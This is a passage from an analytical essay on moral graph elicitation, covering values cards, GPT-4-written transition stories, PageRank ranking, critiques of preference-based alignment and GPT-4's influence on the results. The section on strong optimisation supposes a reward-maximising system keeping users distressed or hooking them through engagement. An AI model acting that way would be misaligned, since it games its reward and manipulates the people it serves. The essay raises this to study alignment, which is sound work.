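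This rule seems more promising than believing what people say about themselves. A participant doesn't need to know exactly what drives their own choices to recognise that someone else has learned something, much as Taylor's readers can see that Pete has grown up. But the rule moves authority away from the person whose values are in question. If a mother values discipline and disagrees with the vote, other people's opinion of a fictional astronomer counts as evidence under the rule that she is mistaken.

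The judgements are also local and comparative. An arrow from discipline to curiosity in one context gives no information about arithmetic drills or piano practice unless someone assumes those contexts are similar. It also doesn't show that curiosity is a good value, since curiosity might only be less bad than discipline. Like the student's answer about learning, the arrow gives an order but no quantities, so it wouldn't help a system decide how much family peace to give up for curiosity. Armstrong's scheme at least gave each preference a weight.

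### Two meanings of 89%

It therefore matters whether people accept the verdict on their own values, and one result in the 2024 paper seems to show that most do. Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant their own card with two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise (section 5.6). They asked whether the participant's card had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed.

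Appendix A.4 instead reports that the researchers asked people with a "less wise" card whether they endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. The appendix cites section 5.6 for this figure, but that section describes no such question. The abstract gives a third version, in which 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair even if others had not voted their value the wisest.

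A losing candidate can accept that an election was fair without thinking the winner was the better candidate. Similarly, a participant could call their card's position fair because they trusted the procedure or were pleased to see another card below it. This kind of acceptance may be enough for the process to be legitimate, since a public institution often needs people to accept decisions they would not have made themselves.

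Only the reading in the appendix helps with the problem of human error. If the mother who valued discipline now endorses curiosity ahead of it, she is saying that her old criterion was less wise, and an AI would have her own testimony to that effect. If she merely thinks the vote was fair, she may still believe the majority was wrong. The 2024 paper's discussion of superintelligence also relies on the stronger reading. It treats participants' endorsement of values that others had judged wiser as a sign that people could check the moral reasoning of a system more capable than they are.

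Section 5.6 is the only part of the paper that explains how the researchers obtained the figure, so the safer reading is that 89% of participants thought their card's placement was fair. Even a direct question about endorsement would have had a weakness if participants saw the same display, because they would have known which card others preferred, and some people go along with a majority. A better test would show participants the two cards without the result and ask which one they would rather use to make choices.

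The appendix applies the figure to the branch of the graph that contains "Religious Adherence", the card of the participant who wanted it used only with fellow Christians. The winning card in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", would have ChatGPT consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. The paper doesn't report whether this participant endorsed it. Her objection to her own card was about whether a faith was true, which is a different concern from personal conscience, so she might well have called the move from her card to the winning one a shift in focus.

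### Stories told in one direction

Taylor's test requires a convincing account of moving from X to Y and no equally convincing account of moving from Y to X. A story about giving up discipline for curiosity addresses only the first requirement.

It is not hard to invent a story that runs the other way. A woman used to follow whatever excited her. She had bought a guitar and a telescope and written half a novel, but hadn't stuck with any of them. Then a neighbour persuaded her to practise the guitar for 20 minutes every day, even when she didn't feel like it. After a year she could play, and she realised that curiosity had only ever kept her going until the work became dull. She concluded that discipline had let her enjoy the things she was curious about. This story seems about as plausible as the one about astronomy. If participants agreed, the pair would fail Taylor's test, and perhaps the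 two values suit different people, or the same person at different times.

Neither the 2024 paper nor the Meaning Alignment Institute's report describes a control in which participants saw the same pair with the story reversed. The Institute's list of answers gives some protection, since participants could call the move a decrease in wisdom. Of the 71 potential arrows with enough votes to consider, the Institute reports dropping only two because people disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper likewise reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed on the arrows' direction. But participants who have just read about an exhausted narrator and his happy discovery have heard only one side, so the story itself may account for some of their agreement.

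A simple experiment could separate the two. Half of the participants would read about moving from B to A, and the other half about moving from A to B. Let f be the share who say yes to the first story and g the share who say yes to the second. If the stories are equally well written, each share can be treated as a general readiness to approve such stories, s, adjusted by a real lean towards A, d:

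f = s + d and g = s − d, so d = (f − g)/2

If 80% approve the move to A and 20% approve the reverse, d is 30 percentage points, and approval depends mostly on the values. If 70% approve the reverse instead, d is only 5 points, and people will call almost anyone in such a story wiser. A study that showed only the move to A would record 80% in both cases and draw the same arrow. A study that showed both moves would find majorities for opposite arrows in the second case.

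Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. The Institute also says that a superintelligent system should be allowed to add to the graph only if its moral reasoning is hard to counterfeit, meaning that the system cannot make arbitrary transitions sound good. Reversed stories would show whether GPT-4's reasoning already fails that condition. The project published its votes and code, so a first look might take very little work if any pairs received stories in both directions.

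The Institute found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values, but both judged the same third value wiser than their own choice. This pattern is harder to explain by a story's charm, and it looks like the balancing we would expect from Chang's theory. It would be better evidence if the third value's card visibly included what the other two were about, because people can also agree on a card that is pleasant and vague enough to offend nobody.

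### Whether the definition is circular

Anyone who judges that curiosity is wiser than discipline seems to need a standard of wisdom, and a standard of wisdom is itself a value. The method would then assume the kind of thing it is meant to discover. The definition of "wiser" doesn't remove the problem. It requires value A to clarify what was "really important" about value B, or to balance B "adequately", and deciding whether A does either is a value judgement. A participant who already loves curiosity may see every move towards it as a clarification.

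Klingefjord and colleagues reply, following Taylor, that a move from X to Y can be justified locally, without reference to an ultimate principle such as maximising pleasure. In one of Taylor's examples, Joe doesn't need a complete theory of love to know that he was confused about Anne. In another, physicists didn't need a final theory of the universe to see that inertia was an advance, and it would still count as an advance if a better theory replaced it. In Taylor's view, an argument for such a move shows only that Y is better than X, "whatever is ultimately true".

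This is a good reply to the demand for an ultimate standard. It is also consistent with the 2018 result, which shows that some normative assumption is needed, but not that it must be the foundation for all the others. If people can recognise particular gains, an AI could in principle learn about human error from many small comparisons without anyone first defining the good life.

The participants' comparisons may still be unsound. In Taylor's cases, the person who holds the old view faces a problem they can't deny. The Aristotelians knew that their theory didn't explain the flight of cannonballs well. Opponents of women's equality argued that women were less capable, and Taylor notes that trying equality proved them wrong. The narrator of the discipline story also has a problem, since he is exhausted and uninspired, but GPT-4 invented his exhaustion. A mother who values discipline and feels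 well has no such problem for curiosity to explain, so the argument gives her no reason to change her mind. Taylor calls the arguments in his cases *ad hominem*, meaning that they start from what a particular person already accepts. The story starts from what a fictional person accepts, and other people then vote on it.

Real transitions would fit his account better than generated ones. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that stories from participants' own conversations might one day replace the generated stories, and the "Religious Adherence" interview already contains one. That participant had changed her mind about abortion and considered the change a gain.

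Her story would not settle the matter for anyone else. People who join a cult also report that their confusion has cleared. Taylor's argument requires that the confusion really has cleared, and somebody has to judge whether it has. Many participants would probably have denied that this woman became wiser, while others would have agreed with her at once. Taylor opens his essay with abortion, as a dispute in which neither side seems able to convince the other. He holds that reason cannot settle disputes between people who share nothing to argue from, and that nobody can tell in advance which disputes are like that. He advises people to "try and see". The trial was one such attempt, but it used stories that GPT-4 had written to end in agreement.

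## From votes to a target for training

A chatbot answering a parent needs a way to choose which card to follow, and a hundred separate verdicts like "curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is an issue" don't provide one. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore store the verdicts in a graph and rank the cards with an algorithm from web search. The ranking adds assumptions about value that no participant voted on.

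### The graph and its parts

Formally, a moral graph is a collection of five sets:

G = (S, C, U, V, E)

S contains the scenarios, situations where it is unclear how a language model should behave. In the trial these were the three questions about abortion, homework and the Capitol riot. C contains the moral contexts, short phrases that pick out a morally important aspect of a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". U contains the participants, V the merged values cards, and E the arrows, each of which applies in one context.

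The elicitation process takes S and U as inputs and produces C, V and E. A language model, not the participants, writes the contexts (C) from the scenarios (S). For example, the homework question is treated as partly about motivation because the model labeled it that way.

The 2024 paper defines an arrow in two ways. In the formal definition, an arrow records that one user thinks one value is wiser than another, but elsewhere an arrow requires a majority. The difference could affect the ranking. A judgment that 40 people share can count 40 times if each vote is an arrow, but if each majority is an arrow, it counts the same as a judgment that passed by five votes to three.

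### Ranking cards like web pages

PageRank, the algorithm Google built its search engine on, treats a link to a page as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well recommended. In a moral graph, the arrows take the place of links.

Imagine a reader wandering through the graph. From each card, the reader usually follows an arrow to a wiser card, picking one at random if there are several, but sometimes jumps to a random card instead. A card's score is the share of time that the reader spends on it. The probability of following an arrow is called the damping factor, and 0.85 is the customary value for web pages. With N cards, the score of card v is

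s(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 Σ s(u)/n(u)

where the sum runs over every card u with an arrow to v, and n(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. From a card that no arrows leave, the reader always jumps, which adds the same amount to every card's score.

Suppose participants have considered how the student should spend an evening when he is tired. Card B directs attention to whatever demands least of him, card A to whatever absorbs him, and card D to whatever absorbs him but still lets him get to bed on time. They have judged A wiser than B, and D wiser than A.

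The reader reaches B only by jumping, which gives B a score of x. A also gets x from jumps, plus 0.85 of B's score, for a total of 1.85x. D gets x plus 0.85 of A's score, or about 2.57x. The scores add up to 1, so they are about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. A and D have one direct vote each, so a simple count would tie them. PageRank puts D first because D beat a card that had beaten another. If the second arrow ran from D to A instead, A would have both votes and lead with 0.57.

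Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. They expect a worldwide vote to produce an average candidate, whereas asking everyone for the best person they know, and following those referrals, might lead to someone exceptional. But a good engineer's referral deserves extra weight because good engineers can recognise one another. The arrows between cards come from participants' votes, not from the cards themselves, and nothing suggests that the people who voted for the arrow from A to D were better judges than those who voted for the arrow from B to A.

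The extra weight therefore depends on transitivity, which means that if A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. The researchers say in a footnote that they assume this, and that it seems to hold for at least one step. Their evidence is the survey about whether cards had ended up in a fair position, but a test of transitivity would require participants to compare the two neighbours of their own card, and nobody asked them to. Transitivity could fail for the student. Someone who wants an undemanding evening might agree that absorption is a better kind of rest, yet find an evening spent keeping track of the time less restful than either.

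### How a beaten card can win

PageRank also divides a card's influence among the arrows that leave it, which has an odd consequence. Suppose there is a fourth card, E, about attending to whatever absorbs the student and brings him together with his friends, and participants judge that E, too, is wiser than A.

| Arrows | B | A | D | E | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B to A, A to D | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 | not in the graph | D |
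| B to A, D to A | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 | not in the graph | A |
| B to A, A to D; E has no arrows yet | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.16 | D |
| B to A, A to D, A to E | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | A |

In the last row, A wins although participants have judged both D and E wiser. The added judgment that E is wiser than A doesn't change A's score, but A now splits its influence between D and E, so D falls from 0.40 to 0.28 and A moves into first place. The same thing happens in this graph with any damping factor strictly between 0 and 1.

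These graphs are invented. The 2024 paper doesn't state the damping factor or any other PageRank setting, and it doesn't report whether any winning card had an arrow to a wiser one in the same context. Anyone could check both in the project's published code and graph. A simple safeguard would be to let a card win only if it has no arrow to a wiser card in that context.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that information about how values fit together could overcome such impossibility results, though they leave the argument to later work. One of Arrow's conditions is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. PageRank violates this condition, because in the example votes about A and E reversed the order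 of A and D. Many voting methods violate it too, and that may be acceptable. But a PageRank ranking then avoids Arrow's result by giving up one of his conditions, regardless of what the information about values adds.

### How orderly the trial's graph was

The trial's 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, so its 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. Klingefjord and colleagues give several reasons why contentious questions produced so little conflict. Interviews uncover the values behind slogans, some values that seem to conflict apply in different contexts, and a balancing value can sometimes settle a real conflict. The researchers left any remaining conflicts out of the graph, so a model trained on it would have discretion there. They say this happened "about 4% of the time", but not what the 4% is a share of.

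They also found one small cycle, in which the arrows lead from one card through others and back to the first. They ignored its arrows when ranking the cards. They expect more cycles on questions that are really about who gains power at whose expense, and their method cannot resolve these. In such cases they would fall back on separate models for different people, or on ordinary voting.

Finding only one cycle is limited evidence that people's judgements of wisdom are coherent, because a graph this sparse would have few short cycles anyway. If 100 arrows joined random pairs of 85 cards, and a coin toss decided each arrow's direction, the graph would on average contain a little over one cycle of three to five cards, as well as some longer ones. The real arrows probably cluster among similar cards, where chance would produce more cycles, so finding only one is still some evidence of coherence.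 However, some of the order may come from GPT-4, because it chose the direction of each story.

Combining many people's answers can also produce a consistent ranking when none of those people has one. Wasson, Song and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of questions. When they averaged each model's answers across the sets, four of the five seemed to rank moral principles consistently. But Gemini's averaged answers fitted one standard model of consistent choice that none of its 12 separate sets of answers fitted. Participants in the moral graph trial judged only three stories each, so we can't tell from their votes whether any one person ranks values consistently.

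The main evidence for PageRank concerns a card called "Informed Autonomy". Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether expert values would rise in the ranking without anyone naming the experts in advance. For the abortion question, they counted women who had considered having an abortion as experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having or considering one, and these had produced 20 different cards. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, at 22%, or about 13 conversations. As they added arrows from more participants, the card rose to the top by PageRank, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly.

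This is the pattern they hoped for, but it concerns only one card out of 20. Any card that finishes first must have risen from a lower position, so the result would be more persuasive if it also showed how the other 19 cards moved in the ranking, and how cards from people without this experience did.

Treating experience as expertise is also a normative assumption. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card had once thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. Her card lost, though the language model could easily have classified her as an expert.

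### Whether cards fit other questions

Klingefjord and colleagues also want cards to be useful in situations that nobody discussed in an interview. To test this, they showed participants cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two.

The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise. If a card from the abortion interviews is just as useful to a parent worried about homework, the graph can cover far more situations than the interviews did. But the same figures could mean that participants had no clear idea which cards belonged where.

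The way the researchers selected the cards makes the near-tie less surprising. They took the 12 cards with the highest approval rates and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six most similar to their own card. A card from another question therefore appeared only if it resembled something the participant had already said they valued. A father whose card is about listening patiently will probably also approve of a card about listening patiently to a frightened girl. The test suggests that people recognise their own values in a new setting, but it provides little evidence of how a typical card would do there.

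Participants passed over about 62% of the cards, so they weren't approving everything. To find out what guided them, the researchers could add cards that clearly don't belong. If a card about weighing conflicting eyewitness reports did as well on the homework question as on the riot question, that would suggest participants weren't distinguishing well between relevant and irrelevant cards. If its approval fell sharply on the homework question while approval of a card about patience held steady, the case for generality would be much stronger.

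The result is also in some tension with the claim that the graph is fine-grained because its contexts make clear when each card applies. If cards do equally well on other questions, a card's original question doesn't indicate where a model should use it. Both claims could still be true if a card's fit depends on the moral context rather than the question. For example, the same card may suit someone in distress about a pregnancy and someone in distress about a child's schoolwork. But the test compared questions and didn't check whether people would reject a card in the wrong context.

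The other evidence is a conversation in which one of the researchers played a parent whose child didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. At each turn, GPT-4 described the current context, matched it to a context in the graph, and used the corresponding card to write its reply. This shows how the graph could work, but one conversation with a designer is a weak test.

### What the graph lacks as a utility function

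A system can use a utility function to decide how much to risk for a better result. If three outcomes are worth 0, 0.7 and 1, the system should choose a guaranteed middle outcome over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. The moral graph can't support this kind of reasoning, because it has no scale. PageRank does produce numbers, but they measure a card's position in the network. Lowering the damping factor from 0.85 to 0.5 changes the scores in the three-card example to 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41. The order stays the same but the gaps shrink, even though participants' judgments about which cards are wiser haven't changed.

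An arrow in the moral graph compares two ways of paying attention, so the graph doesn't directly rank outcomes, such as a student passing his exams or sleeping well. To get from a values card to an outcome, someone has to judge what following the card would involve.

The graph also leaves many cards unranked, some of them by design. For example, curiosity and a healthy family environment are intentionally not ranked against each other. Wasson and colleagues explain that numbers can represent an ordering if it is transitive and complete, where "complete" means that any two options are comparable. But PageRank gives every card a score, so if both cards apply in the same context, it ranks one above the other unless they tie, even though participants had left their order open.

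Training requires the missing scale. Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on the graph. In the first, a model generates several replies to a question, a program looks up the winning card for the context, and people or a language model rate how well each reply follows the card. In the second, a model writes a reply for every card that applies, and engineers use the order of the cards to train a reward model, which gives each reply a single number.

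The scale comes from the raters in the first method and from the training procedure in the second. Engineers usually train reward models by assuming the noisy chooser from inverse reinforcement learning, so a reply that beats another four times out of five scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But if replies based on the wiser card always win, no finite gap is large enough to fit the data perfectly. The size of the gap then depends on technical choices, such as when the engineers stop training. The finished system would still optimise a number, and the participants would have determined the order of the replies but not the distances between them.

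### Under strong optimisation

Ambitious value learning needs a target that resists over-optimisation, which means pursuing a measure so hard that it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the moral graph may help because each value applies only in its own context. Contexts change several times during a conversation, so no single value can dominate the system's behaviour. They add that goals and preferences are only proxies for what people care about, and that values cards capture it more closely.

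The first argument is reasonable for a chatbot that is rewarded for each reply separately. A system that maximises reward over a whole conversation could also influence which context it is in. If it scores best when comforting people in distress, it will score higher if they stay distressed, and the boundary around that context won't stop it from keeping them distressed.

The researchers acknowledge that over-optimisation could still happen within a context. Under the "Igniting Curiosity" card, ChatGPT should attend to moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A good teacher watches for such moments and uses them to help a child learn, and the card relies on its reader already knowing that this is their purpose. A far more capable system that simply maximised them could produce something like the undemanding game that hooked the student.

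Contexts would offer more protection if the system did something cautious, such as asking a person, whenever it met a situation they didn't cover. In the Ritalin conversation, GPT-4 instead matched its situation to a context already in the graph. A program that always uses the closest match will find one even for a situation unlike any that participants considered. The graph's lack of guidance outside its contexts is a safety feature only if the system recognises that no context applies.

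This doesn't show that a utility function would be safer. An optimiser can exploit an error in a utility function anywhere in the world the function covers, and the function's gaps and scales don't help if they are wrong. The graph at least lets people trace a bad reply to a card and a context. But nobody had trained a model on the trial's graph when the paper came out, so the paper's claims about over-optimisation were untested.

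### The case against preferences

Some alignment researchers regard the missing scale and comparisons as strengths. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. On this approach, a utility function can represent what people value, rationality means maximising expected utility, and an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this approach as the dominant technical paradigm.

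One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that some values have no common measure. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a small bonus for moving would persuade them to move, but it usually wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this gap in preferences because it gives each option a number, and either one number is larger or the two are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

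They also object that a preference contains no reasons. Knowing that someone prefers one film to another doesn't tell us whether they would like a third, unless we know what they liked about the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another in this case, if they can, and then acts. The student might judge an evening by how restful it is and by what he learns, decide that rest matters more tonight, and go to bed.

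Values cards fit the first stage well. Arrows to balancing values provide some evidence about the second. The graph contains no evidence about the third, where the student decides to go to bed but picks up his phone instead.

The moral graph paper does not cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. They accept it, and say that an approach based on resource rationality "may avoid" the problem. Resource rationality is the idea that much apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. An AI that assumed this would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer.

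Resource rationality excludes some of the degenerate explanations. For example, someone who carefully economises on effort in order to do the worst thing available is not resource-rational. The greedy pair is harder to exclude. On that account, the student scrolls because he wants to, and working out how to scroll takes very little thought. To reject it, an AI would have to make a further assumption, such as that the student's considered choices reveal his values better than his late-night ones. Resource rationality is therefore one way to supply a normative assumption, but it does not remove the need for one.

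### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, continues the argument. Its authors include Zhi-Xuan and the three designers of moral graph elicitation. They mainly object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, including addiction, advertising and social pressure. Someone who puts their career before their relationships has the same recorded preferences whether they are ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. *Full-Stack Alignment* also argues that a preference model can record that a society stopped accepting slavery, but usually cannot represent this as progress.

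*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system that interacts with people for a long time can satisfy their expressed preferences by shaping what they want, and that a measure of satisfaction alone won't detect this. The paper also warns that aligning a system to a snapshot of changing preferences may misrepresent people's longer-term values. The moral graph records which changes people considered wise, but it captures only their views on the day they took part, so the warning partly applies to it.

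*Full-Stack Alignment* is just as critical of writing values down in ordinary language. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. The paper instead proposes thick models of value, which it compares to a grammar that restricts the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A thick model might require values to be part of living well, to come from a real practice, to serve people across many situations, or to improve on an earlier value. Moral graph elicitation uses the first and last of these.

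The grammar is looser than the comparison suggests, because every line of a values card is itself ordinary language. A model has to interpret "opportunities to guide the user towards their passions" much as it has to interpret "be helpful". The card is more specific, and its arrows give some information about priority, but much still depends on how the model interprets it. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

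### Whether asking about preferences requires a theory of value

In a footnote, *Full-Stack Alignment* reaches a conclusion close to the 2018 result by a different argument. It says that "eliciting preferences effectively requires a theory of value", because a researcher could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons and has to choose a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, the researcher might ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. But the researcher must already know what integrity is to know that these questions are relevant. The paper concludes that researchers who study preferences rely on ideas about value that their models officially leave out.

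The footnote's argument is about which data to collect, so it differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's. Their 2018 paper is not among the 177 works that *Full-Stack Alignment* cites. An observer who already had a person's complete policy would have the answer to every possible question and would not need to choose what to collect, but would still face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

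Someone who works with preferences could also dispute the footnote. An algorithm can choose each question to reduce its uncertainty about a person's future choices as much as possible, without a concept of integrity. It would still need a list of features that choices might depend on, and somebody has to write that list or train a model to produce it. The list is an assumption about what could matter to people, but a much weaker one than a theory of what is worth caring about.

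### What defenders of preferences can reply

Economists have proposed repairing preference models by ignoring choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, correcting preferences for known biases, or giving weight to people's preferences about their own preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that each repair depends on a judgement from outside the model, for example about which conditions are distorting. That is true, and the 2018 result implies that it has to be. But thick models also depend on outside judgements. Most people would accept the small assumption that we should ignore what people buy when they are drunk. Thick models make a much larger assumption, that only criteria that are part of living well count as values.

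Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that preference models also have a practical advantage, because reward and utility functions are compact. A bare list of comparisons between possible worlds would take up enormous space and offer little guidance in a new situation, so any replacement has to be compact too. The moral graph is compact, with 85 cards, but its guidance in new situations depends on a language model that can match a new conversation to an old context. A utility function with well-chosen features might generalise just as well.

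An older defence is that people with incoherent preferences can be exploited. Wasson and colleagues mention the classic case of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge this person a little for each swap around the cycle, until they have what they started with and less money. This is a good reason to remove cycles, as the moral graph researchers did. It is a weaker reason to fill gaps, because a person who can't rank two options can refuse to trade one for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a rational agent's preferences don't need to fit into a single utility function.

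The openness of preference models, which critics dislike, can also be a virtue. A preference model could have recorded that the "Religious Adherence" participant did not want ChatGPT to encourage other religions. The interview left this out because it was designed to find values of a particular form. Defining in advance what counts as a value makes a method less likely to mistake an addiction for one, but more likely to miss something that a person sincerely cares about.

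Critics of preferences also disagree about what should replace them. *Position* (2026) rejects the preferentist approach, but argues that people's coherent and locally accepted preferences often do serious harm, and that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. A commenter in the forum thread *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al* raised a similar worry about moral graphs, asking what happens if people have the wrong values and can't recognise it. *Position* calls for a fixed minimum standard that no preference can override. Moral graph elicitation has no such standard. If most participants approved of a story in which someone learned to care less about outsiders, the arrow would stay in the graph. A minimum standard could remove it, but somebody would have to set that standard without relying on the votes it was meant to overrule.

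## What the language model contributes

In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 wrote the values cards and the stories that participants voted on, and it made several choices that participants never saw. Any of these choices could introduce a view of what matters that no participant held. Relying on a model could also help, if a system trained on human writing has picked up the assumptions that people share when they interpret one another.

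### Where the model decides

| GPT-4's decision | What a different model could change | Who could correct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which follow-up question to ask | Whether a participant talks about a memory, a rule or a role model, and so which concerns come up | Nobody, because participants don't know what else it might have asked |
| Which criteria are only means to an end | Whether reading the Bible for confidence counts as a value | The participant, if they notice what the card leaves out |
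| How to word the card | Which remarks become lines on the card, and how general those lines are | The participant, by asking for changes |
| Which cards are duplicates | How many cards enter the graph, and how support divides among them | The participant who receives somebody else's card |
| Which moves between cards are plausible | Which arrows can exist | Nobody, because participants see only the pairs it picks |
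| How to tell each story | Why the narrator changes, and how appealing the change seems | Voters, who can reject a story but can't rewrite it |

The "Religious Adherence" interview shows how much can depend on the wording of a card. When the participant said that she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about abortion, GPT-4 replied that she seemed to value maturing and reflecting. It asked what she attends to in such moments, but its later questions were about the Bible, and the card doesn't mention growth. A different model could have used the same transcript to write a card about letting one's faith mature through reflection. That card would have been close to "Faith-anchored personal growth", the card that beat hers.

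Merging value cards affects the results too. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among women who had considered an abortion because GPT-4 treated about 13 of their 60 conversations as expressing the same value. A stricter model might have split those conversations into two cards of six or seven each, and a different value might then have come first.

GPT-4 controlled the agenda by selecting which of the 3,570 possible pairs of cards to turn into stories. A pair it didn't select could not get an arrow, no matter how many people would have approved of moving from one card to the other.

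Klingefjord and colleagues discuss a simpler approach that openly relies on a model's judgement. Engineers could tell a model to be "good" or "wise" during training and let it interpret those words. They say this could work, but nobody would know what the model's values were or be able to ensure that they were the best values rather than average ones or ones biased by the training data. The same objection applies to using a model to judge which criteria are merely instrumental and which changes look like gains in wisdom. Participants' edits and votes are only a partial answer, because they can catch a bad card or story but not a question that participants were never asked.

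Researchers could measure some of this dependence without recruiting anyone, by giving the same 85 cards to a second model and asking it to propose pairs. If each model proposed 100 pairs and only 40 appeared on both lists, most of the possible arrows would depend on the choice of model. Researchers could test the merging step the same way.

Testing the interviewer would require interviewing people twice, about a week apart. Half of the participants would get the same model both times, and the other half would get a different one the second time. Suppose independent readers judged that each participant's two cards expressed the same value for 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The 30% mismatch rate in the first group would reflect changes in people's answers and the model's randomness, and the additional 20 percentage points in the second group would come from changing the model.

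### How far a model can move people

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a rousing speech can't easily get people to claim a value they have never lived by. Unlike a speech, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. AI had already beaten laypeople and elite competitive debaters at changing attitudes. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

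Another study in the paper measured donations from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the share donated by 21.3 percentage points, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). These conversations were in writing, which may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage because they usually canvass aloud.

The studies measured attitudes and donations, and someone can give an extra 21p to charity without changing what they attend to in life. The AI was also trying to persuade people, whereas GPT-4 was interviewing people to find out what they cared about. The results are more relevant to the transition stories, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each move seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. A short, fixed story probably has less influence than a conversation, but it only has to sway one yes-or-no vote.

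The trial also produced some evidence that people learned from what they read. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% that they had gained respect for the other participants. They compare this to deliberative democracy, in which people make better judgements after hearing from one another. But GPT-4 wrote the cards and stories, so participants were learning about one another from its account. If that account made religious people sound gentler than they are, participants' new respect for them would be based on an inaccurate description.

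This matters for robustness because a company that supplies the interviewing model has more influence over the process than most outsiders. OpenAI supported the 2024 trial, made the model that ran the interviews, and owned the chatbot that the cards were addressed to. Nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI steered the outcome, but a process meant to guide powerful AI systems should not depend on the supplier choosing not to steer it. Running the same interviews with models from competing companies would make steering harder, though it wouldn't remove biases that the models share.

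### Replacing generated stories with real ones

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "susceptible to model bias" because it relies on GPT-4 to generate plausible changes of values. They propose using real stories from participants' conversations instead, which they expect would make the process more legitimate and more robust.

Their admission covers only the stories. With real stories, the model would still make the other five decisions in the table, and someone would still have to find the stories in the transcripts, shorten them, and decide which card describes the person before the change and which describes them afterwards. In the "Religious Adherence" interview, the participant had moved from concern about herself to a faith that opposes abortion. An editor could present this as a move from selfishness to care for others or as a move from independence to obedience.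 Both versions would be true to parts of the transcript, but they would probably get very different votes.

Real stories would still be an improvement, because people change in both directions. If 30 participants described moving from discipline to curiosity and 25 described moving back, the researchers would know before anyone voted that the arrow was doubtful. The counts would need careful interpretation because people are more likely to tell stories in which they become wiser. Rare but important changes would also be hard to find. Perhaps nobody in a sample of 500 has made the change that would resolve a particular dispute, and then a generated story would be the only way to ask about it.

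### A source of shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must use shared priors "not learned from observations" when they judge what others want. They compared this ability to social skills, which seem simple to people but are very hard to write as an algorithm. Language models have since learned many social skills from examples, and they may have learned to judge what people want too.

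In novels, letters and advice columns, writers often say that someone like the student who scrolls every evening wants to pass his exams but can't put his phone down. They almost never say that he is trying to do the worst thing available and succeeding. A model that predicts human writing well will tend to give the first explanation, so designers who use it can get the shared assumptions without listing them.

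This is consistent with the claim that such priors can't be learned from observation. The model learns from text that people judge the student to be weak-willed, but it can't learn from the same text that they are right. Writing is behaviour, so Theorem 1 applies to the writers as much as to the student. Remarks about weak-willed students could come from writers who understand students well or from writers who repeat whatever parents and teachers like to hear, and more text of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

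The designers therefore have to add a premise, such as "treat this model's interpretation as correct unless the participant objects". This normative assumption is unusually convenient because a single sentence brings in a vast number of detailed judgements. It may also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is complex, because a system that already contains a language model can describe a person's values briefly as "the values that the model would ascribe to him".

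The system still can't select that description on grounds of simplicity, because "the reverse of the values that the model would ascribe to him" is only slightly longer, as Proposition 8 would lead us to expect. Somebody has to decide that the model's answers should count for an outcome and not against it. Hardly anyone would choose wrongly, but this is still a choice about value that the text doesn't determine.

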